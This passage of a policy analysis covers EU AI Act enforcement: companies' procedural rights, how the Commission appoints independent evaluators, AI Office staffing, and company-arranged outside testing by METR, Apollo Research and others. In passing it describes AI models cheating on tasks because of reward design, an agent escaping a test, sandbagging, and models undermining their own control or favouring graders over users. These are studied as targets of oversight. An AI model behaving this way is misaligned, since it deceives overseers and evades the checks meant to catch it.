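Companies may worry more about what the dataset would reveal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, keeping training data secret can help a company defend itself against copyright claims. Article 78 stops the Commission from simply handing the data to a publisher. But the Commission could use the data to show that the company had broken its duty to have a copyright policy, and a public decision to fine the company might encourage publishers to sue.

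### Legal advice and admissions of guilt

The procedural rules don't mention legal privilege or the right against self-incrimination. The EU courts developed both protections in competition cases, as part of a company's right to defend itself. That right applies generally in proceedings that can lead to a penalty, so the courts would very probably apply the same protections under the AI Act.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers. In *AM & S* (1982), the Court of Justice limited it to communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, made for the client's defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers does not qualify. US law would normally protect a memo by OpenAI's in-house lawyers in San Francisco on whether to report an incident, but under these judgments the Commission could demand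 it. Sending a copy of training logs to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

The rule on self-incrimination comes from *Orkem* (1989), which involved a French chemicals company under investigation for taking part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, which the Commission must prove itself.

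Under this rule, the Office could ask a company which tests it ran before release to see whether its model cheats, and request the results, the scoring code and a thousand logged attempts. It could not demand an answer to "Why did you fail to assess the risk that your model would cheat?", because the company could not answer directly without admitting that it had failed. The rule therefore mainly affects how officials phrase their questions and does little to keep training records from the Office.

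The Office called its first requests for information "simple" requests. In competition cases, a company does not have to answer a simple request, so the courts have not treated its answers as forced. But the AI Act provides for fines when a company fails to comply with a request for information, and it does not exempt simple ones. A company could therefore argue that *Orkem* protects it from the first request onwards.

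### The right to be heard

The European Commission's rules give a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that precede a fine, and the company can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page, or roughly 39,000 words in total. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they only contain evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Any document not in an official EU language needs a translation, so a Chinese developer may have to translate its engineers' logs.

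Three weeks is short if the company wants to repeat the Commission's tests. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, which it said would match competition law. It also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit, but the final rules contain no such waiver. BSA argued that written replies may not be enough in disputes about training methods, and asked for an oral hearing and an independent official to oversee the procedure, both of which companies have in competition cases.

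The company can see the evidence against it only after it receives the preliminary findings. On request, it gets every document the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for the internal papers of the Commission and other authorities. These advisers must not be employed by the company or show it the documents, and they have one week to ask for a version they can share with it. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the file at its offices. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from them if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's importance for the company's defence.

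The file might contain a competitor's technical documents, a complaint from a start-up that depends on the company's model, or the questions that the Commission's experts used to test the model. The company needs to know whether the tests were fair, but its engineers could train the next model on any questions they saw. Outside experts could review the questions without passing them on.

If the Commission wants to disclose information from the file that a company considers secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then still decide to disclose the information, giving reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing it. CCIA Europe called the first deadline too short for large numbers of documents, but the Commission left it unchanged.

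CCIA Europe had also requested a hearing before the Commission orders interim measures, but the procedural rules do not provide for one. Article 94 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law. These include a chance to comment before a decision, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge an access decision without waiting for a fine. It has two months to bring a case before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would examine whether the Commission had a valid legal ground, gave adequate reasons and asked for proportionate access. They would probably leave the Commission some discretion over technical questions, such as how many runs an evaluation needs.

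A company that challenges the decision in court must still give access in the meantime, unless the court suspends the decision. To get a suspension, the company has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. A leak of the weights would be irreparable, so an order to send the Commission a copy might meet that test. If the Commission had offered to leave the weights on the company's servers, the company would have to explain why even that was too dangerous.

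The courts have more power over fines. They can increase a fine as well as reduce it, so a company that challenges one risks paying more.

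## The experts who evaluate on the Commission's behalf

Once a company has to give access to its model, the AI Office's own staff can test it, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. These experts may be individuals or organisations. Only the Commission can use their findings to request safeguards or impose a fine.

### How the Commission appoints experts

The Commission usually selects experts through a public call for expressions of interest, in which it publishes its selection criteria and experts apply. Under Article 4 of its procedural rules, it can keep a standing list of experts from such a call and choose from that list without another selection procedure. This would save time if, say, an agent had escaped from a test and the company was about to replace the model behind it.

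The Commission can also appoint a member of the scientific panel directly. Panel members have already been selected and have declared their interests. Under the Commission's rules for the panel, if conducting an evaluation would compromise a member's work on a panel task, the Commission gives that task to another member. The rules have no similar provision for panel work that could compromise an evaluation. For example, a member who had pressed for a qualified alert about a model could later evaluate it, and the company could reasonably complain that this expert had already reached a conclusion.

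For larger jobs, the Commission can use public procurement, in which it describes the work and organisations bid for it. This suits work that takes a team months, such as writing nerve-agent questions that no company has seen.

The Commission chooses the expert in each case. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, platforms hire their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. The AI Act avoids that problem for the evaluation itself, but an expert may still have worked for the company before or hope to do so later.

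### What counts as independent

Independent experts must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) of the AI Act sets for the scientific panel. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, Article 3 of the procedural rules requires it to take into account:

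- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The rules don't explain why earlier work for the Commission counts. An expert who relies on the Commission for income might hesitate to report that its suspicions were wrong, and one who evaluates the same model twice may be reluctant to contradict their own earlier findings. But a standing list is meant to make experts easy to appoint, so the Commission can hardly treat every earlier appointment as a serious objection.

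Contracts with rivals matter because a rival's contractor could have a motive to find fault, and would see secrets the rival would want. Experts can also have ties without a current contract, such as a researcher who left a company three years ago but may still own its shares. Each expert therefore has to make a declaration of interests covering anything that others could reasonably see as compromising their independence, including the circumstances of close family members.

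The experts must remain independent throughout the appointment. They have duties of secrecy, and the Commission must also check their security arrangements beforehand.

### Evaluators who also work with the companies

None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, because the Commission only has to take them into account. Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave the Commission some discretion. Testing an advanced model well takes practice, and until August 2026 only the companies could give outsiders more access than an ordinary customer gets, so the organisations with the most practice have usually had agreements with the companies. For instance, Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and METR tested OpenAI's o3.

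If any contract automatically disqualified an expert, many of these organisations would be excluded. A large company could also sign a small contract with every leading evaluator to leave the Commission with only inexperienced ones.

The Commission can instead look at the details. For example, it could reject an organisation that earns 40% of its income from the company under evaluation, but appoint one that has a single unpaid agreement to test a rival's model. Free access is harder to classify. A million free queries are valuable to an evaluator, and the reference to shared "resources" may be broad enough to cover them.

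A company could still challenge this approach in court. The Act requires independence from *any* provider, and the Commission cannot relax that requirement through procedural rules. A company facing a fine could argue that an expert with a current contract with a provider is not independent, and that the Commission cannot rely on the expert's findings.

The Commission's best reply is that an evaluator can have some kinds of contract with a provider and still be independent. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, so a strict reading would exclude most people with AI expertise. The panel's rules already take a more moderate view, forbidding members to work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission could probably defend using an evaluator with an unpaid access agreement, but it would have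 much more trouble defending one that depended on AI companies for its income.

Companies can send the Commission reasoned observations if they believe an expert does not meet the criteria. The rules refer to experts whom the Commission has already "appointed", so companies can object after an appointment but cannot veto it. The rules set no deadline and don't explicitly require the Commission to tell the company who the experts are.

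The Commission may end an appointment in three situations:

- the expert's circumstances have changed in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence;
- the expert has failed to protect business secrets or other confidential information;
- the company's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last standard is so demanding that a plausible suspicion of bias would not meet it, although the company could raise the same suspicion again if it challenged a fine. The provision also cites the wrong paragraph when it refers to the company's observations, which a court would probably treat as a drafting error.

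A company has no reason to use its right to object against an expert who is too lenient. Outsiders might notice such an expert, but they may lack the information they need. The Commission has to publish the declarations of panel members, but the procedural rules do not require it to publish the same kind of declaration from other appointed experts.

The Office is developing more precise standards for the external evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, proposes scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial independence. The Commission's invitation to the workshop on these standards excluded its own experts and the scientific panel. But if the Office gave an organisation a low score for independence and later appointed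 it to evaluate a company's model, the company's lawyers would bring up the score.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Most work at universities, and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Their expertise includes model testing, cybersecurity and measuring computing power.

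At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries can have more than three. The European Commission lists 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations of interest, so a company or journalist can check them before an evaluation. This is useful because some well-known members have founded or worked for AI organisations. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI. The Commission evidently does not think such a background disqualifies someone from the panel. That seems reasonable, since one member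 among 60 has limited influence over the panel's advice. But a single expert has far more influence over an evaluation, so the Commission would have good reason to examine the same ties again before appointing a panel member to evaluate a model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the panel's rules, members may not take instructions from anyone. The institute also interprets the Act as requiring the Office to actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest. In practice, the panel's secretariat does this, and the Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

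The panel first met in the summer and held the special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The Office needs outside advice on such subjects, but the panel is not a testing team. Its members have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the Office requests, so they get no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

### The €9 million tender

The Office has already bought some outside help. In 2025, it invited bids for technical assistance worth €9.08 million (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each of the six contracts, or "lots".

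| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for the first five lots. The contractors hold workshops with the Office to determine how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should cause concern. They adapt public tests and develop new ones that stay private to the Commission. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief the Office on new developments.

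The Office can order more complex evaluations, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. To assess whether a model could help people make nerve agents, researchers might ask two groups of chemistry students to plan a harmless synthesis of similar difficulty to making one, and give only one group the model. If that group did much better, the result would be stronger evidence of danger than the model's correct answers to a list of questions.

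FAR.AI leads the team for lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work is due to take three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for adversarial testing on lot 4. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won lot 5 with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. That project runs until the end of 2028.

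SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, who were good at paperwork but knew little about AI. He had a commercial interest in encouraging new bidders, but his concern was plausible. The result of lot 1 is reassuring because the winning team is mostly specialists. Technopolis is closer to the consultants he described, although it had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice and brought in academic experts from Leiden and Oxford.

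The independence of these specialists may also be in question. SecureBio, for example, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent for biological risks in 2025. If the Commission wanted the lot 1 team to evaluate an OpenAI model in December 2026, that test would fall outside the 12-month minimum. The Commission could still look further back, and would have to ask about any later contracts. It should also ask the subcontractors, even though Article 3 does not mention them, because an evaluation could depend heavily on their work.

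Winning the tender probably does not make a contractor an independent expert for every future evaluation. The Office ran the tender before the procedural rules existed, and those rules require it to consider independence when it appoints an expert for an evaluation. The tender does make appointments easier, since the Office already knows the contractors and has tests ready.

The €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year over three years. The total is less than the roughly $14 million it might cost to rent the chips for one training run just above the Act's threshold. Most of it pays for testing what finished models can do, and the notice mentions no work on training data, scoring code or checkpoints. To repeat part of a training run, the Office would need its own engineers or a different contract.

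### The Office's own staff

Outside experts can run tests, but officials still have to decide what to investigate, write the access decision and judge whether the results are convincing. Few people are available for this work, and published figures for how many differ slightly.

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's size at 36. In September, the *New York Times* put it at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The figures may differ because of staff turnover or different ways of counting.

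A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together had 71 people when enforcement began. These people also read companies' reports and replies to requests for information, handle incidents and answer complaints.

The Office has grown considerably. In December 2024, it had around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. Voss wanted more than 200 people working on implementation. In autumn 2026, he said that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like.

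McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the Office was adding 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts during 2027, subject to the EU's budget. The 38 jobs and the 40 posts may be largely the same.

The job notice lists many of the skills needed to examine training, including large-scale pretraining and post-training, interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations), data poisoning, the security of weights, and training hardware. But the first contract lasts only a year, with extensions up to six years, and applicants must be EU citizens. So experienced British or American engineers could not take these posts, though they could work for a contractor or join the panel.

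The Office has also struggled to fill senior positions. Its AI safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point. The adviser was to have particular responsibility for testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025).

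Alessandro Abate had the post by the time enforcement began. He has highly relevant experience as a professor at Oxford who studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. However, he is also on the Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November 2026. If he keeps both roles, he could vote on an alert as a panel member and then advise the Office on how to respond to it. He could avoid this conflict by not voting on the alert.

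### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of the technical work that the Office would need for an evaluation. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The figures are from 2025 and the two organisations have different jobs, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much each can spend on testing. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the British government had also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

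AISI has had access that the Office is not known to have obtained, including to a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. It got this access through cooperation with Anthropic. Unlike AISI, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but to use that power well it needs people who know what to ask for and how to use the access they get. AISI also wants to hire such people, and at least two members of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

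## Outside evaluations that companies arrange themselves

Companies were letting outsiders test their models long before the Commission could order them to. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have now committed to letting qualified outsiders test models with systemic risk before release, with some exceptions. The companies choose these outsiders themselves.

### What the Act and the Code require

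Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test those models with state-of-the-art methods, but does not specify who must do the testing. Annex XI, which lists what providers must document, refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. A provider could therefore comply with the wording of both using only its own staff.

The Code goes further and requires "independent external evaluators" to test the model in addition to the company's own teams (Appendix 3.5, in the Future of Life Institute's copy). The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and every signatory must assess at least four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A laboratory's test of whether a model can help make nerve agents does not meet the requirement for cyberattacks, so most companies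 will need several evaluators.

The outside tests are part of the full risk assessment that a company carries out before release and repeats when something undermines its case for safety. During development, the company also runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. The Code exempts these lighter tests from Appendix 3, so the company doesn't have to involve outsiders in them.

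### Who qualifies and what they receive

External evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and proper security procedures. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. Under the Code, a relevant PhD, a published test method or three years' work in the field counts as evidence of expertise. These criteria don't limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from the company, which may be why the Office proposed in October to score evaluators on financial independence.

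Appendix 3.4 applies to internal and external teams alike. They should receive:

- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, output probabilities and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's specification, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days;
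- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, for example to fix bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

This is far more than the few days that some evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But the company can still dispute what the words "as appropriate" require, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access partly to settle such disputes. Evaluators who wanted to check a nerve-agent filter could cite the entry on training data. They would have a weaker case if they wanted to know whether training had rewarded cheating, because the appendix does not mention scoring code or the model's scored attempts.

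The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. The Code doesn't limit how long the company can delay publication of results from tests before release, when a bad result would matter most to the company.

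### When a company can do without outsiders

A company can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of its general abilities and of the abilities relevant to that risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

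The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

Small increases can also add up. The Code seems to let each version become the reference for the next, once the company has completed its assessment and the Office has the report. If ten successive versions each score 2% higher than the one before, the last scores about 22% higher than the original (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The Office could notice this only if someone there compared all the reports together.

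This exception is weakest where a change in training alters a model's behaviour but not its abilities. In the earlier example of a programming reward, training favoured honesty when preferences had a weight of 3 and cheating when they had a weight of 1. Suppose a company retrains its model with the lower weight, and the new version is no better at programming but now cheats on tasks it cannot solve. If the company never tested for cheating, it would not know that the versions differ, and could release the new one before any outsider had examined it.

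The other exception is for a company that tries and fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release.

It is unclear whether a search would count as failed if an evaluator turned down the work because the company offered too little access. A leading developer would find it hard to argue in 2026 that nobody was qualified to test for loss of control or biological risks, because its competitors already work with several organisations that do so.

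### What the Office receives

In its Model Report, the company describes the access and resources it gave the evaluators, explains why it chose them, and states whether their findings influenced its decision to release the model. If it used no external evaluator, it has to justify the exception.

The company also attaches any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A restrictive agreement could keep a critical report from the Office. The Commission could still request the report from the company under Article 91, but only if it knew or suspected that the report existed. The Commission has no power to demand the report from the evaluator.

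### How the requirement changed during drafting

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, called for independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards where appropriate. By the third draft, in March 2025, this had become a separate commitment to obtain external assessments of systemic risk before release, which included model tests. Under that draft, outside assessors could have examined the company's whole argument that its model was safe enough. The final text moved the requirement to an appendix and limited it to model tests.

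The industry association CCIA Europe called the external assessments in the third draft burdensome. Critics also objected on legal grounds that a code meant to explain how to comply with Article 55 should not make something optional mandatory. Supporters could reply that signing is voluntary, and that a company's own tests are weak evidence when it stands to gain or lose billions depending on the result.

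The cost depends on how many companies the requirement covers. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement published with the final text that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. There probably wouldn't be enough qualified evaluators for all of them, so far more companies could rely on the exceptions.

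The narrower wording matters for examining training. Testing a model can reveal that it cheats, but a reviewer of the company's whole safety argument could also ask why the company chose a reward that encouraged cheating and whether anyone had objected.

### Companies that have not signed

A company that has not signed the Code does not have to follow Appendix 3.5, but it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with Article 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A company that uses no outside evaluators would have to explain why its internal tests are good enough.

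The company could argue that Article 55 doesn't require outside evaluators, because the state-of-the-art "protocols and tools" it calls for concern how a model is tested, not who tests it. The Commission could answer that outside testing becomes part of the state of the art once most leading developers use it. The company's reading is closer to the text, but the Commission's will become more persuasive if outside testing becomes routine.

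Signatories can't be certain that they comply with the Act either. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Practice up to summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of the seven companies it compared, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The count includes internal tests, so at most three companies reported substantive outside tests.

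By early 2026, companies were giving outside evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents used inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought.

Meta took part in the pilot even though it has not signed the Code. It could cite the pilot as evidence that it has outsiders test its models, but only for the kind of risk the pilot covered. The pilot would not help Meta show, for example, that it had properly tested whether a model could explain how to make a nerve agent.

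METR also reviews companies' own reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI's role in speeding up research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the sample size and how the questions were framed. This review was much closer to the wider assessment in the Code's third draft than to the model tests in the final text.

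### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Their role would include helping to assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

The arrangement began in October with six people from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether something falls into one of them.

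Anthropic chose the evaluator. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. They include the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which is also one of the Commission's contractors for chemical and biological risks. SecureBio would have to declare its work for Anthropic if the Commission wanted it to evaluate a model.

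The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

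By contrast, METR reported that in the pilot earlier in the year, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Deeper access may simply expose evaluators to more secrets. When these are redacted, the public learns what the evaluators concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. The AI Office is in a better position because it must keep business secrets confidential and could ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence if it needed it to judge compliance with the Act.

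Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that these ties have not kept it quiet. In another exercise, listed on METR's website, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has no legal right to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

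### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, covering the alignment and safeguards of its models and its monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it could be detected in the models' reasoning.

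At 160 working hours a month, six people could put in about 3,800 hours on these questions, far more than the investigators had in the sandbagging experiment. Extra time alone might not have helped those investigators, but Apollo's team will also be able to follow a model through training.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter project with OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

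OpenAI chose all four organisations and agreed a scope with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not examine. The Code does not forbid companies from paying their evaluators, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures.

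Accounts of the assessors' access differ. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a short Chinese report based on state television, lists internal models, source code and training data among what assessors may consult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Both can be true, because an assessor might be allowed to read certain training data without being free to look around as an employee can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

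### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave access to comparable American organisations and had not explained the difference. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

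Anthropic left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and that the week before, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

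AISI depends on Anthropic for access but not for money, because the British government pays for the institute's work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was in a similar position that month, when it received the older Mythos 5.

### Which arrangements would satisfy the Code

| Outside evaluator | What it examines | Who controls publication | Would it satisfy Appendix 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | For loss of control, if METR tests the model before release |
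| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine alignment or control | Apollo, subject to OpenAI's redactions and delays | Probably, for loss of control, on the same condition |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions and delays | Probably not by itself |
| UK AISI on Mythos 5.1 | Nothing before release | Not applicable | No, but other evaluators could |

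Appendix 3.5 requires tests of a particular model, so METR's November report on Anthropic's research would not count, however good METR's access was. METR would have to test each new model for the relevant risk before release, unless an exception applied. METR also uses Anthropic's equipment, which raises a practical issue because Anthropic needs METR's permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of METR's tests.

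Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, which may be more useful than running another test. But the Code calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself. None of OpenAI's four pilots is mainly about chemical or biological weapons, so the company would need other evaluators for those risks.

Leaving AISI out probably did not breach the Code. Companies have to use qualified evaluators but can choose which ones, and the American organisations may well have qualified. Anthropic could also have relied on the exception for similarly safe models if Mythos 5.1 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.1 was on the EU market, the Office should have a Model Report that explains which evaluators Anthropic used and why.

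Even when two companies comply, the Office may struggle to compare their results. At a TechCrunch event in October, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, warned that evaluators use inconsistent methods and may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. She also said that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Do any of these evaluators examine training?

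Apollo's pilot comes closest, because one of its four subjects is whether training gives models a reason to undermine human control. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over what users had asked for. Outsiders can detect such a change only if the company lets them study a model at different stages of training.

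METR has a mandate to examine training at Anthropic under Amodei's pledge, but its November report was about the use of AI in research. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of the results of post-training, but not the rewards used in that training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The Code requires outside tests before release but exempts the lighter tests during development, so a company could comply with Appendix 3.5 without having any outsider present when a model first learned to cheat.

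If Apollo's team started when OpenAI announced the pilot, it will finish around March 2027. The Commission could then ask OpenAI for the team's findings on training, including any that OpenAI redacted from the public version, if it needed them to assess compliance with Article 55.

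## Should independent audits be mandatory?

Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI does not have to invite anyone else when the pilot ends. The AI Act leaves this choice to companies, and the Commission evaluates a model only when it decides to. If audits were mandatory, an independent party would check the claims and conduct of every provider of a model with systemic risk at fixed intervals, even if no one suspected a problem. The EU would have to amend the Act to require this.

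### The argument for compulsion

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Companies know much more about how they trained their models than regulators or the public do.
2. They gain from favourable reports.
3. They can choose their examiners and limit what those examiners see.
4. When a model causes harm, other people bear much of the cost.

If all four premises are true, companies will arrange less scrutiny than the public would want. But the argument for mandatory audits also needs a fifth premise, that auditors with a legal mandate would find out more and report it honestly. The evidence for the first four is fairly good, while whether the fifth is true depends on how the law organises the audit.

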